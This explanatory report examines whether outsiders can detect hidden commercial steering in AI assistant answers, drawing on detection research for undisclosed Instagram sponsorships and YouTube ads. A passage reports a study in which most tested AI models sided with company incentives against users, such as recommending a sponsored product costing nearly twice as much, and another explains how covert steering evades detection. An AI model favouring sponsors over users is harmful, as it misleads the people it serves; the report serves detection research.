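# Can third parties automatically detect hidden commercial objectives in AI model outputs?

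## What a detector has to find, and what outsiders can see

Native advertising is paid promotion that takes the form of the material around it, such as a sponsored article laid out like news. Many countries require advertisers to disclose it. But Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues note in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) that the disclosure need not be prominent and that some publishers make it as inconspicuous as they can. Researchers and volunteers have tried for years to automatically detect undisclosed advertising in social media posts and online videos. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now recommend products inside ordinary prose, so the same problem arises for their answers.

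An output has a hidden commercial objective when an aim to favour a paying or affiliated party shapes it and nobody discloses that aim to the reader. Here, a third party is anyone other than the platform, the model's provider and the advertiser, such as a user, a researcher, a regulator or a maker of blocking software. A detector is any automatic procedure that labels a post, a video segment or an answer as advertising or not.

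Suppose someone about to spend two weeks in Lisbon asks an assistant for a language app, and the answer begins, "I'd start with Verbanda. The lessons take ten minutes, it works offline, and it teaches European Portuguese." (Verbanda is invented.) The model may have learned from hundreds of reviews that made these points, and the app may really be the best fit. Or Verbanda's maker may pay the assistant's operator for each new subscriber, and the operator may have arranged for the app to top every list. The answer could be true and identically worded in either case, so a detector that has only the text must infer payment from features that often accompany it, such as a brand name the question did not call for or a list of selling points with no drawback. It will misclassify sincere answers that have those features and paid answers that lack them.

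Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, give a definition that makes the difficulty precise. Let P(x | u, c) be the probability that the assistant recommends product x to a user with preferences u in context c, and let π be some commercial intervention in how the system produces its answers. The commercial influence is then

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

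where do(π) means that somebody has made the intervention and do(∅) that nobody has. If the assistant would recommend Verbanda in 30 of every 100 answers without the deal and does so in 45 with it, the influence is 15 percentage points. No one of those 45 recommendations is identifiably the paid one, since about 30 of them would have appeared anyway. An outsider also gets to sample only from the system that the company actually runs, so the second term of the subtraction is missing from the start.

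A measured tilt also doesn't reveal who is behind it. An advertiser may have paid the platform, the platform may be favouring its own products, or a seller may have manipulated the material the assistant reads without the platform's cooperation. Qiu and Mei point out that these cases look much alike from outside but need different remedies: disclosure for paid ads, antitrust enforcement for self-preferencing, and better platform security against manipulation by sellers.

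### Where influence can enter an answer

The most visible route is a separate, labeled ad. An illustration in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) shows a grocer's sponsored listing for an enchilada kit below tips for planning a potluck. Software can detect this kind of ad by reading the label, without inferring anything.

A platform can also write the answer first and insert the ad afterwards. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the model writes an ad-free answer and the platform treats each gap between its segments as a possible ad slot. Advertisers have already submitted finished ads and bid on broad genres such as hotels or airlines. The platform estimates how well each genre fits the text around each gap. In an answer about a family trip to New York, for example, an airline's ad appears beside the advice on transport.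 The original sentences keep their wording and order.

Xu and colleagues chose this design partly so that the platform can label every ad, in line with the US Federal Trade Commission's policy against advertising that passes for independent advice. A platform that didn't label them would still be fairly easy to catch, because an advertiser's text typically stays the same for weeks, so identical sentences would appear in answers to many unrelated users.

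In a segment auction, an advertiser buys part of an answer before the model writes it. Heineking and colleagues describe a proposal by Hajiaghayi and colleagues in which the platform auctions each segment, such as a paragraph, and picks the winner based on the bid, the ad's relevance to the question and the chance of a click. The platform adds the winning ad to the model's context, the text that the model works from, and the model uses it to write the segment. The wording is new each time, so a search for repeated sentences won't find it, but the answer still contains a passage about the product that a detector can look for. Promotional text that a language model writes into an otherwise ordinary answer is called a generated native ad.

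Word-level auctions may leave no such passage. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), drawing one, and repeating. In a design by Dütting and colleagues, which Heineking and colleagues summarise, each advertiser's model supplies probabilities for the next token, and the platform merges them, giving more weight to higher bids.

A simple merging rule is a weighted average. After the words "I'd start with", a neutral model gives Verbanda a probability of 30%, and the model that bids for Verbanda gives it 90%. If the neutral model has three quarters of the weight, the merged probability is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.45. That is 15 points above the neutral model, the same influence as before, but with no ad inserted. The merging repeats at every later token, so the whole answer can favour the buyer, including in which drawbacks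 it lists and which rivals it omits. Soumalias and colleagues propose a related scheme that caps how far the final probabilities can differ from those of a reference model built to satisfy users. The cap protects the user but also reduces the effect a detector could measure.

Commercial objectives can also enter a model's outputs without an auction. An operator, the company that builds a product on a model, can write instructions that the user never sees, such as an order to recommend a partner's goods. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in situations where the company's incentives conflicted with the user's welfare, and most models sided with the company in many of them. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much in 83% of cases, and GPT 5.1 brought up sponsored options that disrupted a purchase in 94%. Newer models have since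 replaced both, so the exact rates are dated.

Many assistants also search the web and compose their answers from the pages they find (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). A seller who rewrites its pages to suit such systems can become more visible in the answers without paying the platform. Qiu and Mei cite work in which changes to sellers' product descriptions shifted market share among the products that AI shopping agents chose. The reader gets a biased answer whether or not this counts as a hidden commercial objective, which is debatable because the seller is neither a paying customer of the platform nor an affiliate.

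Finally, a provider could skew the data or ratings it trains the model on. The preference for Verbanda would then be in the model's parameters, and there would be no ad, instruction or doctored page to find.

Influence by any of these routes can also work without naming a product. Qiu and Mei treat product mentions as the most observable tier of advertising, above framing a whole category, steering users towards an action and slowly shaping their preferences. An answer that dismisses free language courses as a waste of time helps every paid app, including Verbanda, but a detector that looks for brand names would miss it.

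### What the large assistants do in late 2026

According to public documents, the major deployments use labelled ads. Qiu and Mei reviewed the official documentation as of May 2026. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot placed ads below the answer and visually separate from it. Perplexity stated that advertisers could not pay to appear among its related products, and Anthropic stated that Claude would stay free of ads. Qiu and Mei knew of no production system that had publicly disclosed an open auction for placing sponsored content in generated text.

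OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free tier and the low-cost Go tier, and by October the programme had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). OpenAI says it selects ads using services, models and code separate from those that produce the reply, and that a different model writes a neutral introduction for each ad. According to OpenAI's account in Search Engine Land, the answering model has no information about when an ad is present. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a newer format that shows visual ads during image generation.

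Google also labels its ads, but it has moved them much closer to the answer. In May 2026, Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* announced tests of two formats for AI Mode, its conversational search. One of them, Highlighted Answers, places an ad in the assistant's own list of recommendations. Google's example is a list of language apps for a trip. In both formats, Google's Gemini model writes an explanation of the product inside the labelled ad. PPC Land's *Google AI Mode ads blend into answers* objects that a sponsored item between two organic ones gains credibility from the list even when it is labelled.

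Google later tested ads that look like normal AI Mode text, links included, under the word "Sponsored", as Schwartz reported in September in *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode* (2026). In October it tested a carousel that mixed sponsored and unpaid products. A Google spokesperson said that every sponsored listing carries a label, but Schwartz could not tell from screenshots whether the items under the heading "All products" were sponsored (*Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, 2026). The same month, Google extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions (Sood, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, 2026). It is now preparing ads for the Gemini app, according to Adegbola in *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (2026).

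These accounts come mostly from the companies themselves and cover only the ads on display, so they can't show whether the answer above an ad is as independent as OpenAI promises. They also provide little data for building detectors. In January 2026, Heineking and colleagues knew of no public dataset of real ads generated by language models, so researchers have had to make their own.

### How to score a detector

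Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of ads that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are ads. The false positive rate is the share of ad-free items that the detector flags, and prevalence is the share of all items examined that are ads. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low.

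Precision depends on prevalence, and therefore on where somebody uses the detector:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all items that are ads the detector flags. The denominator adds the share that are ad-free items it flags by mistake. In an invented example, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% runs on 10,000 answers.

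| | 50% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with ads | 5,000 | 100 |
| Ads flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Ad-free answers flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| F1 score | 0.92 | 0.26 |

The detector is the same in both columns, but at 1% prevalence more than five in six of its alarms are false because the vast majority of answers contain no ads. To reach 90% precision at that prevalence with the same recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, one-fiftieth of its current rate. A good score on a test set in which half the items are ads is therefore weak evidence about performance on real traffic, where nobody outside the companies knows how common hidden ads are.

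Human review, the usual remedy for false alarms, is of limited help here. Someone reviewing the 585 flagged answers in the right-hand column sees the same text as the detector, and that text may not be enough to tell whether a flag is correct.

### Three positions of an outsider

Someone who reads one output at a time, such as a user with a browser extension, has the least evidence. Conventional ad blockers use lists of web addresses, patterns of network requests and the behaviour of scripts. Heineking and colleagues observe that a blocker for generated native ads has only textual clues. It might run a classifier trained on examples, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to decide whether another model's output shows a given behaviour. Either might find a promotional passage, but neither can detect a rise from 30% to 45% in how often a model recommends Verbanda, because each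 answer that recommends it is ordinary on its own.

In principle, outsiders can detect such a shift by sending the model many queries. This requires black-box access, the ability to send a model questions and read its answers without seeing its weights, instructions or training data. The natural test is a matched comparison, which changes one factor, such as the sponsor, holds the rest fixed and compares the answers. At conventional statistical settings (5% significance, 80% power), detecting a shift from 30% to 45% takes roughly 160 answers on each side, while a shift from 30% to 33% takes about 3,800 on each side.

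Finding a baseline for comparison is harder, because an outsider cannot switch the deal off. Comparing ChatGPT's ad-supported tiers with Plus and Pro, which carry no ads, would not isolate the deal's effect, since any difference could also come from different models or settings. OpenAI selects its labelled ads partly by a user's past chats, and if hidden influence worked the same way, a researcher's new test account might never show it.

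Links, payments and software traffic can be evidence of the commercial relationship itself. A link may carry a code that earns somebody a commission, a contract may name a sponsor, and a browser may contact an advertising server while the answer loads. Researchers already study the labelled ads that ChatGPT serves, for example in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026). But if the company biases the answer on its own servers, through instructions or merged token probabilities, the biased words arrive in the same stream as the rest, with no separate request to intercept. A browser extension would then record an ordinary reply, though a regulator that can demand contracts and instructions might still find the deal.

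## Classifiers for undisclosed sponsored posts on Instagram

Researchers training a detector for Instagram have an advantage over those studying AI answers, because many influencers disclose some of their paid posts with a hashtag such as #ad or with Instagram's "paid partnership" label. Researchers can train a classifier on thousands of these labelled ads, and they hope it will also recognise undisclosed ones.

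### Training on the ads that people disclose

Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) illustrate the standard method in *Closing the Loop*. They collected 294,600 posts by 100 American influencers and searched the captions for #ad, #advertisement, #spons and #sponsored. The 1.72% of posts with at least one of these tags became the positive examples. For each of these, the researchers drew two untagged posts at random as negative examples, because a classifier trained on the full collection could be right 98% of the time by labelling every post unsponsored. They then deleted the disclosure tags so that the models could not rely on them. They trained the models on posts from before 2022 and tested them on posts from 2022.

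The method's weakness is that it labels all untagged posts as unsponsored, even though some may be undisclosed ads. The training data contains 2,000 of these negative examples for every 1,000 disclosed ads. If a fifth of untagged posts are ads, 400 of those 2,000 examples are mislabeled, and they train the model to classify undisclosed ads as unsponsored.

If undisclosed ads read like disclosed ones, labeling them as non-ads would mostly lower the model's scores for all ads, and a lower threshold could make up for it. But people who hide a sponsorship may also write differently from people who declare one. The model can then learn to separate disclosed ads from everything else, including hidden ads. A test set labeled the same way won't reveal the problem, because it counts every hidden ad the model finds as a false alarm.

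### Two early systems

Zarei, Ibosiola and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising and Detecting Sponsored Influencer Posts on Instagram*, monitored about 12,000 accounts that had used ad hashtags and collected roughly 7,000 posts with those hashtags and 27,000 without. Their classifier used an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in order, and drew on the caption and hashtags, the numbers of likes, comments and mentions, and profile details such as the author's biography and follower count. On a balanced test set, it reached 89% accuracy, 88% precision and 87% recall. The paper's description of its training data does not mention removing the ad hashtags. If they were left in, these scores partly measure how well the classifier recognizes those hashtags.

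Zarei and colleagues then ran the classifier on about 20,000 untagged posts, and it flagged 17.7% of them. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) correctly reports this figure as a share of posts without a disclosure. As a share of all posts in the collection, it would be about 11%. The rate was 4.3% for influencers with over a million followers and 24% for those with 10,000 to 100,000.

The researchers checked half of the flagged posts by hand. They judged that 81% of these promoted a product and 11% had been flagged by mistake, and they could not decide on the rest. The check did not establish whether anyone had been paid for the promotion. The researchers did not check the posts that the classifier had passed, so nobody knows how many ads it missed.

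The 11% is also hard to reconcile with the test scores. A precision of 88% and a recall of 87% on balanced data imply a false positive rate of about 12%. At that rate, false alarms could make up as much as two thirds of the flagged posts. Either the reviewers were generous, or many of the apparent false alarms in the test set were mislabeled undisclosed ads.

Kim, Jiang and Wang (2021) built a model that used the objects in each photo and a network linking influencers, posts and brands, as well as the caption. Their dataset contained 1.6 million posts that mentioned a brand, from about 38,000 influencers. When posts named the same brand within a few days of each other, the model also pushed their scores closer together, because brands often hire several influencers for one campaign.

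The model ranked posts by how likely they were to be sponsored. Two of the researchers inspected the 200 highest-ranked posts without a disclosure and agreed that 92% were ads. For BERT, a general-purpose language model that they trained on the captions alone, the figure was 58%. A regulator with time for 200 cases would find such a ranking useful. But the test set had more than 270,000 undisclosed posts, and the top 200 are weak evidence of how many ads ranked lower.

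### Accuracy on the undisclosed ads themselves

Measuring accuracy on hidden ads requires someone to label them. In *Closing the Loop*, four annotators read 1,283 captions from 2022 and judged 654 of them to be sponsored. Of those, 599 (91.59%) had no disclosure. The researchers compared logistic regression, which weighs individual words and short phrases, with BERT and with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The first column of results in the table comes from the paper, and the other two are derived from the paper's F1 scores.

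| Model | Undisclosed ads found | Disclosed ads found | Unsponsored posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 28.7% | 49 of 55 | 16% |
| BERT | 10.9% | 50 of 55 | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.0% | 54 of 55 | 48% |

The two trained models found about nine in ten disclosed ads and missed most of the undisclosed ones, as expected if they had learned to separate disclosed ads from everything else. GPT-3.5 was not trained on these labels, so the mislabelled negatives could not bias it. However, its 89% is much less impressive than it looks, because its prompt instructed it to favour "sponsored" when in doubt and it flagged almost half of the posts that the annotators considered unsponsored.

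In *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*, Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2024) applied the method to over a million posts by 400 influencers in four countries between 2010 and 2022. They trained a separate BERT model for each country on equal numbers of disclosed and undisclosed posts. The F1 scores below use the standard labels, in which every undisclosed post counts as unsponsored.

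| Country | F1 score | Posts with disclosed ads | Posts flagged as undisclosed ads | Undisclosed share of all ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.90 | 2.2% | 12.3% | 85% |
| Germany | 0.88 | 16.4% | 4.6% | 22% |
| Netherlands | 0.89 | 1.2% | 15.4% | 93% |
| United States | 0.87 | 1.9% | 13.4% | 88% |

Bertaglia and colleagues credit Germany's high disclosure rate to its many court cases on hidden advertising. Disclosed and undisclosed ads together make up 15% to 21% of posts in every country, which suggests that German influencers disclose more rather than advertise more. That is plausible, but some lower German courts had said that influencers should tag all their posts as ads, so the German training data may include unpaid posts labeled as ads.

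The researchers tested only the American model on hand-labelled undisclosed ads, and it found 151 of 224 (67.4%). They assume the other three models would do about as well.

BERT had found only 10.9% in the earlier study, which used the same pretrained version and apparently the same collection of American posts. The two studies used different proportions of negative examples, different lists of disclosure terms and different annotators, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. Because the result changed so much between two similar set-ups, it is a poor guide to how well a classifier would do elsewhere.

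Estimates of how common hidden ads are also conflict. Law students judged 36.8% of a random sample of undisclosed American posts to be ads. A model that finds two thirds of those ads should flag at least 25% of undisclosed posts, but this one flagged about 14%. In the 2023 study, which covered much the same group of influencers but labelled only posts from 2022, annotators put the share at 49%.

### Cleaning up the negative examples

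Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, dealt with the mislabelled negatives directly, though on Twitter rather than Instagram. They collected over 100 million posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands, including 773,393 disclosed ads. They used as negatives only undisclosed posts that contained a common conversational phrase, such as "last night", and no phrase typical of disclosed ads, such as "use code". They then deleted these phrases so that the classifier could not just relearn the filter. On held-out examples, the classifier had a recall of 89.2% and a false positive rate of 8.2%.

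The classifier flagged 24.0% of the remaining undisclosed posts. Some of these flags are false alarms, and the classifier also misses some ads. If p is the true share of ads, the flagged share equals recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate) = (0.240 − 0.082) / (0.892 − 0.082) ≈ 0.195

From this, Ershov and colleagues estimate that Twitter users posted about 19 million undisclosed ads for these brands, or 96% of all their sponsored posts. When they repeated the analysis with randomly chosen undisclosed posts as negatives, as in the standard method, the estimate fell to about 3.5 million, or 82%. Changing the negative examples thus changed the percentage by 14 points and the count more than fivefold.

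Ershov and colleagues treat 82% as a lower bound. The 96% may be too high because the filter selects unusually chatty posts as negatives, so the classifier may mistake ordinary posts with a more businesslike tone for ads. Both estimates also use disclosed ads as a stand-in for hidden ones, and there is no direct way to test with these data how similar the two are.

### Asking a language model to apply the law

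A language model can be prompted to classify posts without being trained on disclosed ads. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on 1,143 posts by influencers listed in an official Dutch register. The posts included 592 disclosed ads with the disclosures deleted, 127 posts that experts judged to be undisclosed ads, and 424 that they judged unsponsored. Each model had to decide whether a post was an ad under Dutch rules and give legal reasons. The prompt included either the names of two advertising codes, their full text, or their full text with official explanations.

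Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, with an F1 score of 0.93 when given the full legal text. It found 93% of the undisclosed ads and incorrectly flagged 12% of the unsponsored posts. Logistic regression found 86% and incorrectly flagged 27%. Providing more legal text did not reliably improve detection. GPT-5 nano found 87% of the undisclosed ads when given only the names of the codes, but 76% when given the full legal text. Stronger models have since replaced both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano.

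The score of 0.93 includes the disclosed ads, which a regulator doesn't need to look for. Among the other 551 posts, Gemini's rates correspond to about 118 correct flags and 51 false ones, a precision of 70%.

A program that flags every post mentioning another account with an @ sign would match Gemini almost exactly, because 93.7% of the undisclosed ads contained such a mention, compared with 12.7% of the unsponsored posts. Gemini may use subtler evidence, but these results don't show that it does. The experts may also have relied on mentions when labeling the posts. Mentions would be little help in detecting sponsorship in AI answers, because an assistant asked for a language app will name apps whether or not anybody has paid.

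The legal reasoning was weaker than the classification. When the prompt gave only the names of the codes, about 80% of the explanations cited no provision. When it gave the full text, nearly all cited one, though sometimes the wrong one. Even with the full text, Gemini misread cues in 6 of its 21 explanations of undisclosed ads. A typical error is mistaking a friend's account for an advertiser's. A senior legal scholar read four explanations from the prompt with the most legal material and likened them to the work of "a rather poorly performing first-year law student".

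### How far annotators agree

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with annotators, who don't know which posts were paid for. In the 2023 study, the four annotators gave the same label to only 52% of the 50 posts that all of them read. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.53. The law students in the four-country study agreed more, with an alpha of 0.74.

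The Dutch experts also reached 0.74, and two of them agreed on 92.6% of posts, but only after setting aside the 10.3% they were uncertain about. The models also performed worse on 95 posts where the two experts had disagreed or been unsure. The best F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.80 on these posts, and logistic regression scored 0.57.

Ershov and colleagues removed the disclosure hashtags from disclosed ads and showed the posts to Twitter users on a crowd-work site. 34% of the participants failed to identify the posts as sponsored. A detector that perfectly matched labels from people like these would reproduce their mistakes.

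Help from a language model makes annotators more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Bertaglia and colleagues gave some annotators a list of words that GPT-3.5 had flagged as signs of an ad, with a short explanation. Unanimous agreement was 8 percentage points higher in this group. Four people labelled the same posts with and without this help, and their majority label matched GPT-3.5's on 78.5% of posts without it and 87% with it. They may have noticed more ads or started to follow the model. If they followed the model, scoring GPT-3.5 against their labels would partly measure its influence on them.

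Payment records would show whether an undisclosed post was sponsored. Ershov and colleagues point out that only regulators' investigations could produce a dataset of posts known to be secretly paid for, and that none exists because enforcement is so weak. Researchers also can't easily check each other's detectors. *Computational studies in influencer marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of influencer marketing and found that 73% had no accessible dataset.

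### What regulators automate

Regulators have used software mainly to reduce the number of posts people have to review. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority monitors influencers' disclosures partly with automated techniques from its own data unit, according to *Closing the Loop*. The Dutch advertising industry's self-regulator, Stichting Reclame Code, faces far more posts than its experts can view, and platforms don't let outsiders search their databases thoroughly. Commercial monitoring tools filter posts by keyword, but Gui and colleagues, one of whom works for the Dutch body, report that so many ordinary posts get through that experts spend much of their time on posts without advertising. An independent jury decides disputed cases and gives its reasons.

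The published figures come mostly from sweeps, in which officials examine a selected group of influencers. Ershov and colleagues list several. In one, the European Commission and national authorities examined 576 influencers and found that only 20% systematically disclosed their advertising. Smaller sweeps in France, Spain, the UK and Ireland found non-disclosure rates between 50% and 80%. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission learns of cases mainly through complaints, and by early 2025 it had not fined any influencers.

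### Ways to evade a classifier

Influencers did not rewrite their ads to evade a detector in any of these studies, so how far accuracy would fall is unknown. But the ads studied did rely heavily on a few cues. Zarei and colleagues examined the sponsored posts their model had identified and found that 94% named the product or its maker in plain text, 91% mentioned its account and 53% contained a call to action such as "link in bio". If an influencer left out these cues and just held up the product in the photo, a text classifier would have almost no evidence that the post was an ad. Gui and colleagues note in their review that posts which only tag a brand are already hard to classify, while discount codes and affiliate links make an ad easy to spot.

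But according to Ershov and colleagues, sample contracts from marketing agencies require the influencer to include specific hashtags, terms and links. A post without a brand name or a link is harder to detect, but it probably also sells less, and the brand can't easily track what it sold.

Unusual disclosure wording also adds mislabelled posts to the training data. Researchers find disclosed ads with a fixed list of terms, so a post that discloses its sponsorship with a phrase that is not on the list is labelled as a negative.

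An influencer could also spread a promotion over several posts. She might complain about bad sleep on Monday, show a new bedroom on Thursday and name the mattress brand a week later. A classifier that processes one caption at a time might flag none of them. Kim and colleagues' model connects posts that name the same brand at about the same time, but here only the last post names the brand.

Influencers have so far had little reason to try to fool detection software. Ershov and colleagues argue that the risk of detection and punishment is too low to change how influencers write. If so, the accuracy figures in these studies come from ads that mostly weren't written to fool software, and accuracy could fall once a regulator started issuing fines based on a classifier's output.

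## Crowdsourced marking of sponsored segments in YouTube videos

YouTube creators often read ads aloud in the middle of a video, in the same style as the rest of the video. SponsorBlock is an open-source browser extension that relies on viewers to find these ads and then skips them. Ajay Ramachandran, who built and maintains it, released it in July 2019. According to SponsorBlock's *How it works*, another group had tried earlier that year to find the ads with a neural network but abandoned the project.

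### How one viewer's mark reaches everyone

A viewer who notices a sponsored segment clicks a button in the video player where it starts and again where it ends, then picks a category. The two times go into a public database without anyone having to approve them. When other people with the extension open the same video, the extension finds the times in the database and skips the segment. Users can then vote the segment up or down, and one that falls to a net score of −2 disappears for everyone.

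When several people mark the same passage with slightly different times, the server sends each user one of the versions at random, with better odds for versions that have more votes. SponsorBlock calculates these odds with a square-root function so that an early version with many votes can't permanently keep a better one from being shown. With a plain square root, a version with 100 votes would be ten times as likely to appear as a version with one vote, rather than a hundred times.

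SponsorBlock's sponsor category covers cash deals, products the creator received for free, giveaways supplied by another company, and affiliate links, which earn the creator a commission. A creator's own merchandise and unpaid shout-outs belong in a separate category, which users can also choose to skip. Other categories cover material that isn't advertising, such as intros, recaps and reminders to subscribe.

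Viewers often can't see the facts that separate these categories. Under the rules in SponsorBlock's *Unpaid/Self Promotion*, the category depends partly on whether the creator received money as well as the product, and on how much of the promoted company the creator owns. A plug for a company that the creator largely owns counts as self-promotion, but a plug for Nebula, a streaming service that shares its revenue with creators, counts as a sponsorship because no creator owns a considerable part of it. A mark in the database is therefore a viewer's judgement about a commercial relationship, like the annotators' labels on Instagram.

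Experienced contributors can become VIPs, who act as moderators. According to SponsorBlock's *VIP Guide*, applicants need at least 25 submissions going back at least a month, and their segments should be consistently good. A VIP's downvote removes a segment immediately, while an upvote locks the segment so that it takes priority over similar ones and ordinary users can't vote it away. VIPs can also close a video to new submissions in a category once satisfied that nothing is missing.

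By its own count, SponsorBlock has received more than 17.7 million segments, including some that aren't sponsorships. The extension has 2 million users on Chrome and about 707,000 on Firefox, according to its store listings. Anyone can copy the database under a non-commercial licence, but individual votes and hashed IP addresses stay private.

### ChildSafeAds 2026

An open database of marked ads lets researchers find sponsored videos without relying on creators to disclose them. In *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026*, a competition in which teams build systems for the same data, Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2026) used the database to study channels likely to reach children and teenagers. They argue that authorities can't start with disclosures alone, because an earlier audit of affiliate-sponsored YouTube videos found disclosures in only about 10% of cases.

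They downloaded the database on 5 May 2026 and selected sponsor segments with more upvotes than downvotes, keeping one per video. They removed clearly adult-oriented channels using keywords and GPT-5.4. For each remaining video, they collected the segment's transcript, the video's title and description, and a sales page linked from the description. They dropped 1,116 of 4,985 candidates because no link led to a usable page. The final collection contains 3,360 videos from 939 channels.

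On 17 July 2026, 1,529 of these videos (45.5%) lacked YouTube's "Includes paid promotion" label, so a regulator who searched only for the label would have missed them. Creators may still disclose an ad without the label by naming the sponsor aloud or in the description. Under the task's labels, 515 videos (15.3%) are undisclosed advertising, with no disclosure in the transcript, the description or YouTube's label. Another 868 (25.8%) are inadequately disclosed, meaning that a disclosure exists but may not be clear enough for a young audience.

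These percentages can't be generalised to YouTube as a whole. Every video in the collection contains a passage that a viewer recognised as an ad and marked, so ads too subtle for anyone to notice are missing.

The disclosure labels are also uncertain. GPT-5.4 produced them after the organisers and a legal expert had reviewed samples and revised its instructions. The organisers then had a second model, GPT-5.6-luna, independently label 504 of the videos. GPT-5.4 had found inadequate disclosure in 118 of these, and GPT-5.6-luna disagreed on 98 of them. The 25.8% figure would probably have been much lower if GPT-5.6-luna had labelled the whole collection.

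Entrants had to answer three questions about each segment:

- What would the consumer receive? There were five options, such as physical goods or digital services.
- What kind of product was it? Systems chose one or more of twelve categories.
- Which aspects might need legal review? The six flags included misleading claims, undisclosed advertising and direct exhortation, which means pressing a child to buy something or to get an adult to buy it.

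The data contain only ads, and none of the questions was about whether a segment was an ad, so the results do not measure how well software detects advertising. The organisers scored each question by macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, so a label that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs hundreds of times.

The 21 entries had mean scores between 0.493 and 0.735. The table shows the top three, the best entry that used only transcripts, the median entry and the lowest.

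| Entry | Evidence used | Commercial type | Product category | Legal flags | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | All | 0.850 | 0.755 | 0.600 | 0.735 |
| 2nd | All | 0.805 | 0.790 | 0.583 | 0.726 |
| 3rd (Nürnberg NLP) | All | 0.646 | 0.824 | 0.653 | 0.708 |
| 7th | Transcript only | 0.731 | 0.697 | 0.529 | 0.652 |
| 11th | All | 0.591 | 0.698 | 0.578 | 0.622 |
| 21st | Transcript only | 0.478 | 0.557 | 0.443 | 0.493 |
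| Always the most common label | None | 0.127 | 0.033 | 0.085 | 0.082 |

A single video may have decided the order of the top entries. Only one of the 503 test videos had the commercial type "other", and it was worth about a fifth of the score on that question. The system in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* never predicted "other" in its final entry. It trailed the best score on commercial type by 0.203, and its developers could not explain the gap. If the leading entry labeled that video correctly, the video accounts for nearly all of the gap. Nürnberg NLP would have finished first, with a mean of about 0.775, if it had also labeled the video correctly and nothing else had changed. The second-placed entry included three labels its team set by hand, and it scores 0.654 without them.

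Four teams published papers on their systems, and Bertaglia and colleagues compare what each source of data added, which is more informative than the ranking. The linked sales page helped identify the product, raising the product score by 0.128 for one team and 0.116 for another, but it did little for the legal flags. The two teams that gave a prompted model the text of the relevant laws found that it helped no more than short definitions of the flags. Gui and colleagues had found much the same with Dutch Instagram posts.

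Systems may also have recognised particular advertisers. By one team's count, 70.4% of the test videos promoted an advertiser that also appeared in the labelled data. The organisers separated the training and test data by channel but not by advertiser, so nobody knows how far the scores would drop for advertisers absent from the training data.

### Finding segments from the transcript

If software could find sponsored segments automatically, the first viewer would not have to mark them. Reddy, Yu and colleagues (2021) at Spotify made an early attempt with podcasts in *Detecting Extraneous Content in Podcasts*. They looked at where listeners skipped ahead or stopped listening, had people label the transcript around those points, and trained BERT to classify each sentence. Given the preceding sentence as context, the model reached 87% recall and 69% precision. Its targets included social media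 links and plugs for other podcasts as well as ads.

That precision was measured on passages chosen because listeners had skipped them, and about 24% of the sentences in those passages were extraneous. The false positive rate works out to roughly 12%. If only 5% of the sentences in a whole episode were extraneous, precision would fall to about 27%. An outsider would also struggle to repeat the method because the platform owns the data on where people stop listening.

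Large language models removed the need to train a dedicated detector. Kok-Shun and Chan (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for Sponsored Ad Detection and Keyword Extraction in YouTube Videos*, gave GPT-4o 421 transcripts from six educational channels. They prompted GPT-4o to find the ad and return its text, start time and duration, or to return nothing if there was no ad. It reported 109 ads in 243 automatically generated transcripts and 101 in 178 human-written ones.

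Kok-Shun and Chan describe this as effective detection, but they report neither precision nor recall. They looked at a small sample by hand and acknowledge that no human verified the dataset's labels. For one channel, SciShow, GPT-4o reported 49 ads per 100 automatic transcripts and 82 per 100 written ones. Without verified labels, it is unclear whether GPT-4o missed ads in the rougher automatic text or the videos with written transcripts had more sponsors. Kok-Shun and Chan could have partly checked the labels against SponsorBlock's database, since its users have probably marked many videos on channels this popular.

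SponsorBlock can also supply training data. SkipSponsor, a browser extension available since at least 2022, uses a model trained on the transcripts of more than 300,000 videos that SponsorBlock's users had marked. The extension shows a skip button when it detects a sponsor, even if nobody has marked the video. Its store listing gives no figures for how many ads it misses or how often it offers to skip ordinary content.

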